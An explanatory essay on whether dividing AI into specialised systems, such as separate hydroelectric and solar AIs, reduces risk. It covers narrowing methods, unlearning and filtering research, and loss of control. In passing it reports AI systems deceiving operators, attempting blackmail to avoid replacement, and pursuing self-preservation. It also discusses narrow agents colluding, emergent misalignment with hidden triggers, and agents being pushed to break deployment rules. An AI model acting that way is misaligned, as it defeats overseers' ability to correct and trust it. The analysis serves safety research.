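# Separate AI systems for separate energy sources, and whether specialising AI reduces risk

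## The proposal and the argument behind it

One proposal for making artificial intelligence (AI) less dangerous is to divide work among many specialised systems, each with a small, stated set of tasks, instead of a few general ones that will attempt almost anything. In energy, for example, one AI would handle hydroelectric power and another solar power, so that a fault or intrusion in one would leave the other working.

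The energy version can be read in two ways. The systems may *work on* different energy sources, so that one AI forecasts river flow and schedules the turbines at a dam while another forecasts cloud cover and manages solar panels. Or they may *run on* different sources, so that one AI's computers draw their electricity from a dam and another's from a solar farm. Only the first reading restricts what each system is for. Two AIs of unlimited breadth could satisfy the second, which restricts only what each system depends on, as long as their power came from different sources.

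No author seems to have worked out either version in detail. People discuss the idea informally, and the related published arguments are for specialised AI in general.

### Models, systems and agents

An AI *model* is a program trained on data to turn inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or last week's rainfall into a forecast. An AI *system* is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as an interface, filters, software tools and connections to other machines. Any scheme for dividing AI has to distinguish between them, because separate systems can share a model. A utility could buy a hydroelectric assistant from one company and a solar assistant from another, and both might send their questions to the same model in the same data centre.

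The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term *general-purpose AI* for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks and have no single function or domain. The term also covers models that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The report therefore includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact. A general-purpose system need not do all its tasks well. The report calls current abilities "jagged" because leading systems excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a stronger notion and means AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. A power company can consider whether to entrust all its plants to one general-purpose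 system without taking a view on AGI.

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) judge how specialised a system is by the number of tasks that outside users can ask it to perform. A system can be very large internally and still count as specialised if it offers few services and its makers specify them well.

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. How much it can change in the world depends on its *affordances*, the actions open to it through its tools, accounts, machines and network connections. A forecasting model that displays a number on an engineer's screen has almost no affordances. Connecting the same model to the controls of a dam's gates gives it a dangerous affordance, although the model itself has not changed.

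Serious harm can come from three sources. An *accident* is a failure that nobody intended, such as when a model forecasts more snowmelt than arrives and the operators release water that they will need in August. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example by breaking into a grid operator's network. General-purpose AI already has some of the necessary skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The report judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, but its evidence ends before December 2025.

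They also linked the danger of losing control to three features of where people deploy a system: how critical the setting is (energy grids are among their examples), what resources and channels the system can reach, and what permission it has to act. A company can change all three without making the model less capable, which is one reason dividing AI might help even if the underlying models stay general.

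### Three ways to divide AI

*Division by domain* gives each system one subject area. Researchers at two American national laboratories have built an AI "digital twin", a virtual replica, of a hydroelectric plant at the Alder Dam in Washington state, according to EE Power's *Smarter renewables*. It helps operate the plant and lets scientists test other uses of AI there. PV Tech's *How artificial intelligence will change solar O&M and asset management* describes a two-year analysis of 316 solar plants in the United States, which used the output of neighbouring plants to work out how bright the sun was and where clouds were coming from. The method measured generation 8% more accurately. Neither tool needs the other's data, and a company could keep them apart at little cost.

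*Division by function* gives each system one kind of work, such as forecasting, planning, acting or checking. Water Power Magazine's *What are the main challenges in hydropower management* names two such jobs at a dam: predicting how much water will flow into the reservoir and scheduling maintenance. An operator could assign these to separate systems, and the forecasting system would need weather and snow data but no access to the maintenance schedule.

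*Division by supply* makes each system depend on its own source of electricity. C3 News Magazine has suggested that AI companies build data centres beside wind farms, solar farms and hydroelectric dams, citing cost, efficiency and sustainability. If a company installed a different AI at each site and gave it no other source of power, its systems would be divided by supply.

An AI system can be narrow in function but broad in domain, such as a model that forecasts output for dams, solar farms and wind farms. It can also be narrow in domain but broad in function, such as an agent that forecasts a dam's inflow, plans releases and opens the gates. The agent looks more dangerous because it can act on its own mistakes. Giving hydroelectric power to one AI and solar power to another therefore does not determine how much either may do with its own energy source.

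### Published relatives

The nearest published argument for using separate AIs for different energy sources is in *Employing Domain-Informed AI for Energy Planning and Decarbonization under Uncertainty* (2026), a United Nations University policy brief on planning electricity grids in a changing climate. By "domain-informed" AI, the brief means algorithms that developers tailor to one area of application and whose training is more transparent than that of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. It argues that these algorithms will often outperform general-purpose ones and are easier for planners to understand. It also proposes that regulators classify opaque deep-learning models as severe operational hazards.

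United Nations University does not, however, separate hydroelectric power from solar power. It also recommends that regulators require integrated models covering the links between energy, water, communications and transport, so that planners can see how weaknesses in one network affect another. It thus supports AI that is narrow in purpose and easy to inspect, but gives no support to using separate AI systems for different energy sources.

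El-Mhamdi and colleagues make the wider case. Their central idea for safety is *least privilege*, a rule from computer security that gives each component only the access its task needs. If a component is faulty or an attacker takes it over, the harm is limited to what that component can access. They compare this with the separation of powers in a constitution. As a warning, they cite the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud services, which compromised American institutions. They think it may have endangered all of Microsoft's customers because the services are so closely connected.

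The idea of running AIs on different energy sources resembles other proposals only loosely. In *The Limits to AIs*, a blog essay written "with Claude" (an AI model), Ugo Bardi starts from the ecological rule that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. He expects AIs to escape this competition with people by moving into orbit, where a solar panel continuously receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Each satellite would carry panels that power one AI, but all the AIs would use sunlight and exchange data through an orbital network. Bardi therefore envisages AIs that are separated from humanity but still connected to one another.

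A forum post, *What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?*, comes closer to separating AIs from each other. It raises the possibility that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, will develop as an "ecology" of specialised agents, partly because different environments impose different limits on energy and materials. This is a forecast, and it gives no reason to expect that designers could produce such specialisation by assigning power sources. Another post, *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, treats energy infrastructure as an extra layer of monitoring and control over AI, whose failures may be only partly correlated with those of other safeguards. The post concedes that off-grid generation would weaken this layer. That is a problem for dividing AIs by energy source, because an AI with a private dam would be harder to monitor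 through the public grid than one that bought its power there.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from these parts, the case for dividing AI rests on five claims:

1. Developers can make an AI system narrow and keep it narrow.
2. A narrow system can do less harm than a general one, and people can check it more easily.
3. Separate systems fail separately.
4. Separate systems do not combine into something with a general system's reach.
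5. People can keep up the division although general systems are useful.

If all five premises hold, a world with many specialised AIs should be safer than one with a few general AIs, but each premise is open to doubt.

Developers can narrow a system through its training, its permissions or its instructions, and some of these limits are much harder to bypass than others. A hydroelectric assistant, for example, may be a general language model instructed to discuss only dams. Anyone who gets past that instruction can still use the model's other capabilities.

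The claim about harm links two separate properties, how narrow a system's task is and how much damage it can do. A dam controller does one job, and engineers can test it against a list of floods, droughts and equipment faults, but its worst failure could still flood a valley. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves warn that a component with few privileges may be very dangerous when other components, or people, act on its output without checking it. Their example is a language model that writes email replies, which an attacker can exploit to spread a spam worm.

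The most direct argument for using two AIs where one could do the job is that they would fail separately. The opposite is *correlated failure*, in which separate systems fail at the same time more often than chance would predict. A hydroelectric AI and a solar AI could fail together because they share a model, a software supplier or a network, or because the same heatwave and drought are unlike anything in their training data.

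El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a computer builds every computation from elementary operations, each extremely specialised, so in principle any general capability is a composition of narrow ones. A system made of specialised parts may therefore still be general. AI systems might *collude*, acting together towards an end that the people in charge of them do not want. Or a company might write software that passes each request to whichever specialist can handle it, and unintentionally create a general system.

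The pressure against keeping the systems separate is partly statistical. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite Stein's paradox, which shows that, with three or more separate sets of data, learning from all of them jointly can give a lower expected error overall than learning from each alone. They reply that the result ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from, when some may be private and an attacker may have tampered with others. The pressure is also commercial, since software companies gain from offering connected products that do everything. El-Mhamdi and colleagues grant that generality may serve a system's owner by making the system more autonomous and resilient, but they argue that people who depend on it may have the opposite interest. This leaves open whose interest would prevail.

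The case for AIs that work on different energy sources depends on all five claims. AIs that are only powered by different sources need not be narrow, so the claim that a narrow system does less harm doesn't apply to them. Separate power supplies still mean that a power failure at one site stops only one AI, and that operators can cut the electricity to one without affecting the rest, but they don't limit what an AI can do while its power is on.

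### What "less risk" can mean

People who say that specialised AI lowers risk may mean that there will be fewer failures, that each will be smaller, or that a very large failure will be less likely. A change that improves one of these can make another worse.

Suppose a utility replaces the single controller for its dams and solar farms with two, one for the dams and one for the solar farms. Two systems can now fail, so unless each is more reliable than the old one, failures will probably be more frequent, though each will usually affect only some of the plants. The chance that everything fails at once may drop a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much the two controllers have in common. If the utility instead keeps the single controller and spends its whole testing budget on it, failures may become rare, but any that remain can affect every plant.

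Which of these measures to use depends on the source of harm. For ordinary accidents, a utility might accept several small outages to avoid a blackout. An intruder needs only one way in, so more systems may mean more break-ins, each with less to steal or damage. If people lose control of an AI system, they may get no chance to correct a mistake, so the likelihood of a single very large failure matters more than the other measures.

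Variety among AIs does not always make the large failure less likely. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports experiments with AI agents that compete for a limited shared resource, such as charging slots. At each step, every agent decides for itself whether to try for the resource, without knowing the resource's capacity or the number of other agents. When the resource was scarce, mixing different AI models increased dangerous overload, although the danger fell when the agents formed "tribes". The agents all drew on one resource, so the finding is relevant to a hydroelectric AI and a solar AI that feed the same grid, but not directly to AIs that share nothing.

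## What makes an AI system specialised

The case for dividing AI depends on the claim that developers can make a system narrow and keep it narrow. Checking this claim requires a definition of "narrow", and at least three are in use. A chess engine is narrow under all three, but a general chatbot whose owner has told it to discuss only dams is narrow under some and not others. The difference matters because a power company that wanted a "hydroelectric AI" now would probably set up that kind of chatbot.

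### Three definitions of generality

The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, defines generality by range of purposes. Recital 97 says a general-purpose model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its maker puts it on the market.

Developers cannot easily check a model against such wording, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That much computation is typical for training a model with a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data. The Commission singles out language because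 models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that transcribes speech and took 10²⁴ FLOP to train meets both conditions, but the Commission does not regard it as general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently. A model of weather patterns or physical systems that took as much computation to train is not general-purpose either. That example would probably cover most of the forecasting a dam or a solar farm needs.

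El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that it is unclear where one purpose ends and another begins. If a social media platform uses a language model to translate posts, the model's purpose could be "social media", "translation" or merely predicting the next fragment of text. Choosing "social media" makes the model look very general, but by the same reasoning basic encryption software would be even more general. Revenue is no better as a measure of generality. Leaked documents showed that OpenAI and Microsoft privately tied AGI to hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, and by that standard BlackRock's trading software would probably be more general than any language model.

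Their own measure is the number of tasks that outside users can request. To apply it, they suggest counting the functions in a system's application programming interface (API), the list of commands it accepts from other software. They admit that this is not fully rigorous, since one function can be broader than another. A language model is an extreme case, since it may have a single function that takes text and returns text, yet users can ask it for a poem, a contract or a computer program.

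Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, rejects the idea that language models are narrow because their makers train them to do one thing, predict words. Predicting text well takes many different abilities. He treats generality as one of three separate properties:

- *Autonomy* is independence of action. It is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
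- *Generality* is breadth of scope. It is strong if a system has many applications, performs tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it and can learn new ones.
- *Intelligence* is competence. It is strong if a system matches human experts on the tasks it does best.

Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that have all three properties at or above the level of the best human experts. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter in the online edition of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he considers systems with only one of the properties the least problematic and expects systems with two to take major efforts to manage.

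Applied to four systems, the definitions give these results:

| System | Range of purposes | Tasks that outside users can request | Autonomy, generality and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Not general-purpose | Specialised: it offers one service | Strong in intelligence only |
| Self-driving car | Not general-purpose if its model can only drive | Specialised: a passenger can request only a journey | Strong in autonomy, and in intelligence if it drives as well as an expert |
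| Protein-structure predictor | Not general-purpose if it can only model structures | Specialised: it offers one service | Strong in intelligence only |
| General language model told to discuss only dams | The model is general-purpose; the product built on it may not be | One service on paper, many if the instruction fails | Strong in generality, whatever the instruction |

Sources sometimes disagree even about the easy cases. The International AI Safety Report counts the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because it is adaptable, whereas Aguirre gives AlphaFold as an example of a system without strong generality. He classes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games and video games, as strongly general. The Commission says a model trained specifically for chess or video games is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else. Aguirre and the Commission can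 both be right about MuZero, because the learning program can master many games but each trained copy plays the game it has practised. The disagreements come from judging some systems as they stand and others by what people could turn them into.

The EU AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from the system built around it. Under *Recital 100*, a system that incorporates such a model counts as general-purpose only if it can serve a variety of purposes. The model inside the dam chatbot remains general-purpose, but whether the chatbot is also general-purpose depends on how well its instruction restricts it. Aguirre's definition of a narrow system is stricter. The system must have a fixed and quite limited scope, and its makers must have designed and trained it specifically for its tasks, so an instruction added afterwards would not make the chatbot narrow.

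For safety, knowing why a system cannot do something is more useful than knowing whether it counts as "narrow". An ability is *absent* if the system would have to learn it from scratch, and *blocked* if the system has it but something prevents its use. A system that lacks an ability and one that has it blocked can behave identically in every test, but the second can use the ability if the block fails.

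### Building a narrow system from the start

The most direct way to specialise a model is to train it only on data from its domain. A model that predicts the flow into a reservoir can learn from years of rainfall, snow depth and river levels. It has no vocabulary, so nobody can prompt it to write a fraudulent email. Because it has learned only its own task, anyone who wanted it to write emails would in effect have to build another model.

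Such a system can still surprise its makers, but only within its task. Aguirre compares narrow AI to conventional software in this way. A leading chess program may play moves that no human could have predicted, but it will only play chess. It is hard to predict even what kinds of things a general-purpose AI will do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and it developed many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre attributes this to the training text, which contains the products of many different tasks, so a model has to learn something of each task to predict the text well.

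Training on domain data alone suits systems that work with numbers better than systems that work with language. A hydroelectric assistant that answers engineers' questions in English has to learn English, and if it were trained only on dam manuals, it would probably converse poorly. Adding enough ordinary text to fix this would also teach it a good deal about law, chemistry and people.

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed a way round the problem, which is to begin with a general AI and remove what it knows while keeping its ability to learn. MDL stands for *minimum description length*, the length of the shortest specification of a system. Drexler assumes that AI can already rewrite other AI systems to make them better by some chosen measure. The measure would ordinarily be intelligence. He would ask instead for the smallest system that can still pass a broad set of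 tests after suitable teaching:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, smallest size that still passes the tests) → distilled AI

The first "initial AI" rewrites the second. The compression should discard vocabulary, history and most of biology, because they take up a great deal of space and a system can learn without them. It should also discard any plans the AI has for the outside world, because a specific plan has to contain facts about that world. Drexler cites human infants, who know no words at birth, as evidence that a learner can manage without such content.

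Engineers would then teach copies of the empty learner one field each and record everything they put in, a practice Drexler calls "knowledge metering". They could compress each specialist again to remove its ability to learn. They could also restore it to a saved state after every task so that it did not accumulate information from its work. Fixed inputs and outputs, such as engineering specifications instead of conversation, would limit it further.

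After the first compression, the system lacks the facts but is still fully able to learn them. A hydroelectric specialist at that stage stays narrow only while people control what it reads. The second compression therefore matters more for safety, although it also leaves the specialist unable to learn from a new kind of flood.

Drexler recognises that a capable system may infer things nobody taught it. He points out that it could not guess the vocabulary of Chinese, but that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much it could work out from samples of informal knowledge about the world. He also assumes that engineers can start the process before the AI tries to obstruct it, if necessary by going back to an earlier saved version. He reports no experiment, and he makes strong assumptions about self-improving AI.

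In current practice, "distillation" usually just means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Lee, Foote, Infanger and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to test how a model's behaviour can differ from its underlying abilities. They took a model with an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate a model that had never acquired it. The imitation was successful, but a little retraining brought the ability back. The researchers then trained a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate a model in which they had suppressed the ability. The new model learned the wanted behaviour but acquired little of the hidden ability. In its strongest form, a variant of this method produced a model as resistant to retraining as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation.

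The tests used small models and simple language and arithmetic tasks, so they don't show that a company could extract a safe dam specialist from a leading chatbot. They do make Drexler's idea of starting from an empty learner look sensible. They also mean a buyer cannot establish that a system is narrow just by checking that it declines questions outside its field.

### Removing knowledge from a general model

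Developers can also keep a model general but limit its knowledge of subjects that worry them, either by filtering the training data or by suppressing that knowledge after training.

Filtering has the stronger experimental support. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. Their filter searched for documents containing particular terms and passed these to a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text) on the subject, more than ten times as much training as models given protection after the main training could resist. The researchers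 saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers tested only up to ten thousand steps, so the knowledge could still return after more. They also found that a filtered model could use the dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool, because it could still read and apply facts it had not learned. A hydroelectric assistant that had never read about solar power could therefore still work on solar power if it had access to the web.

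In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed a much larger field, medicine, from training data. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. The method worked better on larger models. On medical text, the largest filtered models performed as if they had been trained with about 7,000 times less computation. This is encouraging for specialised AI because medicine appears all over the internet and is much harder to isolate than a few weapons papers.

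However, both experiments removed one field from a general model, whereas a hydroelectric AI needs almost everything removed except one field. A developer who kept filtering until only hydropower remained would be training on domain data alone, and would again have to find a way for the model to learn English. Filtering can make a general system safer in a particular respect, but doesn't make it specialised.

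Filtering also has to happen before training, and few companies can afford to retrain a large language model just to change the selection of text. *Machine unlearning* is cheaper. Developers train a finished model further to suppress its knowledge of a chosen subject. The model then answers questions on that subject badly, which could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that it remains in the model unused.

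In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning erases facts from a model. They divided the facts that should have been erased into two sets, so that neither could be deduced from the other. They then retrained models on one set and asked them about the other. If unlearning had erased the facts, relearning one set should not have helped with the other. When the facts came from the models' original training, the models regained 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy, so most of the knowledge had never been erased.

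Later unlearning methods aim to resist such recovery, but Casper and colleagues reported in 2025 that even the best withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. That is far fewer than the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, a large enough difference to matter even if the tests were not identical. Filtering prevents a model from forming the knowledge that unlearning mostly just blocks.

How long unlearning lasts depends partly on who can access the model's parameters. If the developer has published them, anyone can retrain the model, and nobody can recall the copies. A power company that rents access to a model on the developer's own computers cannot retrain it without the developer's knowledge, and neither can an intruder who has only stolen an employee's password. Unlearning may last much longer in that arrangement because the developer guards the parameters, though the developer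 could still undo it.

### Leaving the model general and limiting its use

A company that cannot change the model can still limit its affordances, for example by giving it a feed of reservoir levels but no account on the dam's control system. This applies the principle of least privilege to an AI. The model may still contain the knowledge needed to open a gate, but the restriction is in the equipment around it, so persuading or deceiving the model doesn't remove the restriction.

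The block lasts only until someone changes the connections. Adding an account takes minutes and requires no knowledge of AI, and a busy engineer might do it just to avoid typing the same settings twice. Under Aguirre's definition, a *passive* system must be very limited in its ability to act without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. A chatbot that becomes an agent once someone connects it to a few tools would not meet this definition.

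Drexler's fixed inputs and outputs would restrict the system further. For example, the general model could receive only river levels, weather forecasts and the state of each turbine, and software could accept only a release schedule within set limits from it. Users could not then ask it for a poem or a computer program. This system is specialised by the measure El-Mhamdi and colleagues use. It also avoids the weakness of counting API functions, because its one function is narrow. However, engineers could no longer converse with it, which may have been why they wanted a language model.

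Instructions are the weakest way of narrowing a system. An instruction such as "Discuss only dams" leaves the model and its connections to other systems unchanged. The limit holds only if the model keeps following its owner's instruction when a user, or a document it reads, gives it a different one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants tried to make AI agents break the rules of their deployment. More than 60,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and an attacker whose attempt fails can usually try again.

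An owner can make an instruction harder to evade by adding a second model that screens questions and answers. This is worthwhile, but the screened model still has the abilities of a general system. The claim that developers can make AI narrow and keep it narrow is sound for a river-flow forecaster, as long as nobody retrains it for another purpose, but for a conversational assistant, today's methods mostly produce a general model with some abilities removed or blocked.

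### Narrow training with broad effects

The most popular way to produce a specialist is *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished general model further on a smaller set of examples. A utility could fine-tune a language model on dam records, safety manuals and past conversations with engineers, using far less data and computation than it would need to build a model from scratch. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a model legally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original, which suggests that fine-tuning normally changes a model very little.

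Fine-tuning adds skill in the domain without removing the model's other abilities, but it can also change how the model behaves outside that domain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning answers contrary to what its developers and users would want, about 20% of the time. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

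Comparison models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the change, so additional training in programming does not explain it by itself. The change also did not appear when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, even though the code was equally flawed. The models seem to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code and carried what they learned into other subjects. In some versions of the experiment, the misaligned behaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed it.

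*Nature* published a later version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in January 2026. The paper reports the effect in several leading models, including one from Alibaba, with misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. The rate varies greatly with the model and the questions, and misaligned models also answer many questions normally. Developers therefore cannot assume that narrow training will have only narrow effects, though the finding does not mean that every fine-tuned system turns malicious.

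In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad advice in a single field, such as medicine, and tried to make them give bad advice only in that field. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for changing the models' behaviour in other fields. Without the penalty, the models learned to give bad advice more broadly. This broad change fitted the examples more efficiently and was more stable when the researchers disturbed the models' parameters. A general model already has something like a character that gives bad advice, and making that character appear more often is apparently simpler than learning to give bad advice only about medicine.

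Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore a model's earlier behaviour. They also identified patterns inside the model that were associated with the misaligned answers, which might provide a warning. Both methods depend on the developer suspecting a problem, and a company that bought a dam specialist and tested it only on questions about dams might have no reason to suspect one.

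A utility with accurate, honest records faces less risk, since harmless code produced no such effect. But operating records are not always honest. Suppose a dam's staff had for years released more water than their licence allowed and recorded smaller figures. An assistant fine-tuned on those logs might learn to understate releases, and might also become less honest about maintenance costs or the weather. A river-flow model trained from the start on the same logs would make bad, possibly dangerous, forecasts, but it couldn't become dishonest about anything else because it can only forecast river flow.

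## How much harm a narrow system can do

How much safer a narrow AI system is depends on the kind of harm. The case for narrow systems is strong for loss of control, much weaker for misuse and mixed for accidents.

### Taking control from people

An AI system would need many different abilities to take control from people and keep it. It would have to plan over weeks or months, predict how people would react, persuade or deceive some of them, and obtain money or computers. It would also have to know that it is a machine and that someone can switch it off. A program that schedules turbines from river levels and electricity demand has none of these abilities, even without safeguards to block them.

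Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give this argument a more exact form. They treat agency as a matter of degree and divide it into affordances and two further parts:

- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program has it, because it plays to win. A model that only estimates which label best fits a photograph does not, though it would acquire a preference if its developers gave one label twice the weight of another.
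- *Intelligence* is knowledge, together with the ability to learn and to reason from what one knows.

In their view, an AI system needs all three to threaten human control, so taking away any one should remove most of the risk. Narrowing a system limits its intelligence.

A system that knows enough about its situation may resist people without being malicious. Continuing to run and having plenty of resources help a system reach almost any long-term goal, so a capable agent may pursue both. Bengio and colleagues think such subgoals are likely to emerge whatever the original goal was. But to arrive at them, a system has to represent its own existence, the people who could stop it and some action that would prevent them from doing so. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without a model of the world that includes itself. A dam controller may have a goal and be able to move the gates, yet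 be unable to form the idea of protecting itself. The exception would be a specialised system whose makers train it to survive or dominate, as a military might.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the same contrast with real products. In *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (2025), he cites studies in which generative AI deceived its operators or attempted blackmail when its survival was threatened. He says that AlphaFold and the driving systems of Waymo, a robotaxi company, won't do this because their operating parameters are much narrower.

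Marcus's two examples are safe for different reasons. AlphaFold produces a structure but cannot act on it. A Waymo car has a destination and a heavy vehicle to get there, and lacks only knowledge beyond driving. The car is the better test, and Marcus seems to be right about it. A driving system may run someone over, but it could not blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it, unless its makers had built it on a general language model.

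Bengio and colleagues are more cautious than Marcus. They say that narrowing a system cannot remove the risks of agency entirely, but people might operate narrow agents safely if the remaining risk is small enough. They would also restrict the system's actions to its own field, keep its planning horizon short and have a second, trustworthy AI check the actions it proposes. They add that narrow systems might collude.

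Their own preferred design, *Scientist AI*, would have broad knowledge but no goals. It would answer questions on any subject by estimating how probable each answer is, and would carry no memories from one question to the next. A power company could use it as a broad adviser that cannot act, instead of using a specialised controller.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn the adviser into an agent by writing software that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do next and then carries out the answer. That agent would have very wide knowledge, whereas one made the same way from a river forecaster would know only about rivers. Restricting a system's knowledge therefore limits this risk more reliably than giving it no goals.

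### Whether useful work can stay narrow

This protection would be worth little if narrow systems could do only trivial work. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, argue that the most valuable scientific work demands broad planning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published their report, but they speak only for themselves. They have in mind AI that could carry out projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, or speed them up enormously. They call a task "hard" if it has these features:

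- There are vast numbers of possible courses of action, and very few of them succeed.
- People can describe the outcome they want but not the steps that lead to it.
- The work is novel, so the AI must do things that its training did not cover.
- The work is diverse, so the AI needs many different skills.

They define the pursuit of an outcome mathematically. Let *a* be the system's early actions, *s* the state of the world some time later, and *g* whether the system achieved its goal. The goal concerns outcomes if

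I(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another, and ε is a small number. Once an observer knows the later state, the actions that produced it reveal almost nothing more about whether the system succeeded. "Have the reservoir 90% full on 1 June" is a goal of this kind. A rule such as "never change the flow by more than a tenth in an hour" is a constraint, because an observer checks it by looking at the actions, and the water level in June adds nothing. Barnett and Gillen expect powerful AI to combine goals with constraints, as a chess player seeks checkmate within the rules, but they think that goals will drive most of its problem-solving.

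Their reason is that a hard task presents too many different obstacles for anyone to prepare a response to each. Working out a response when an obstacle appears takes less computation than preparing for all of them, and it is the only way to handle an unforeseen one. The AI can judge an improvised response only by whether it still leads to the outcome. An AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles this way can probably overcome another similar one. It will also have to learn undiscovered facts and skills that nobody has taught it, so it can't stay within the field its makers trained it in.

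Engineering also tends to spread into other kinds of work. Barnett and Gillen give the example of a fusion rocket, whose designer must deal with a steel producer, test the steel and then renegotiate or find another supplier. A system that could do the whole job would need to understand contracts and people as well as plasma. If it pursued the rocket single-mindedly, it could treat a manager who wanted to cancel the project as another obstacle.

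Nate Soares presents the objection as a dilemma for Drexler's idea of building advanced AI as a set of separate services. He addresses an imaginary Drexler and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real one. Either the separate AIs lack the heart of intelligence and are irrelevant, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of making AI safe. By "irrelevant" Soares means unable to protect the world from general AI that someone else builds. Narrow systems that can't do this could still cause harm, for example if they ran every dam in a country.

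One possible reply is to accept the second half of the dilemma and allow a single component to be highly capable, provided that people give it a formally specified objective and check its designs against the specification before they build anything. That might work, but the specification and the checking would then provide the protection, and narrowness would contribute little.

Barnett and Gillen concede that some economically useful tasks, such as writing relatively simple code, lack the features of a hard task, and that AI can easily be both capable of them and safe. Running an existing dam seems to be one of these easier tasks, unlike inventing a new kind of power station, because the equipment is familiar, the records go back decades and the operators know what they want.

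AlphaFold shows how much a narrow tool can contribute even to research. Google reports in *Gemini for Science* that, by its own count, AlphaFold has helped more than three million researchers, including in work on malaria vaccines and enzymes that break down plastic. However, the researchers chose the questions, and AlphaFold did one step of the work. By contrast, Barnett and Gillen calculate that an AI that made research 30 times faster would be doing 97% of the work, and they think such an AI could very likely do nearly all of it.

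AI of that kind is in demand. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes agents as having transformed coding within a year and suggests that scientific research may be next, from proposing hypotheses to designing experiments. Anyone who uses only narrow tools must pay people to do the planning between steps. A utility loses little by this because it already employs those people, but a laboratory racing to cure a disease would lose a great deal.

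### Losing control without a takeover

Narrow systems might weaken human control even if none of them sought to. Organisations find it easier to pursue a goal they can measure, such as revenue, than one that is hard to measure, such as whether customers are better off. Those with measurable goals tend to outgrow the rest. Developers who train AI by trial and error need something to measure, so AI may strengthen this tendency. As automated reasoning shaped more decisions, human judgement would count for less, and society would move towards whatever scores well on the chosen measures.

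At a hydroelectric company, one AI might raise the output of the turbines, another might cut maintenance costs, and a third might increase trading profits. All three measures could improve for years while fish disappeared from the river and the engineers forgot how to run the dam by hand. None of the systems would have planned this, and giving each one a smaller task would not prevent it.

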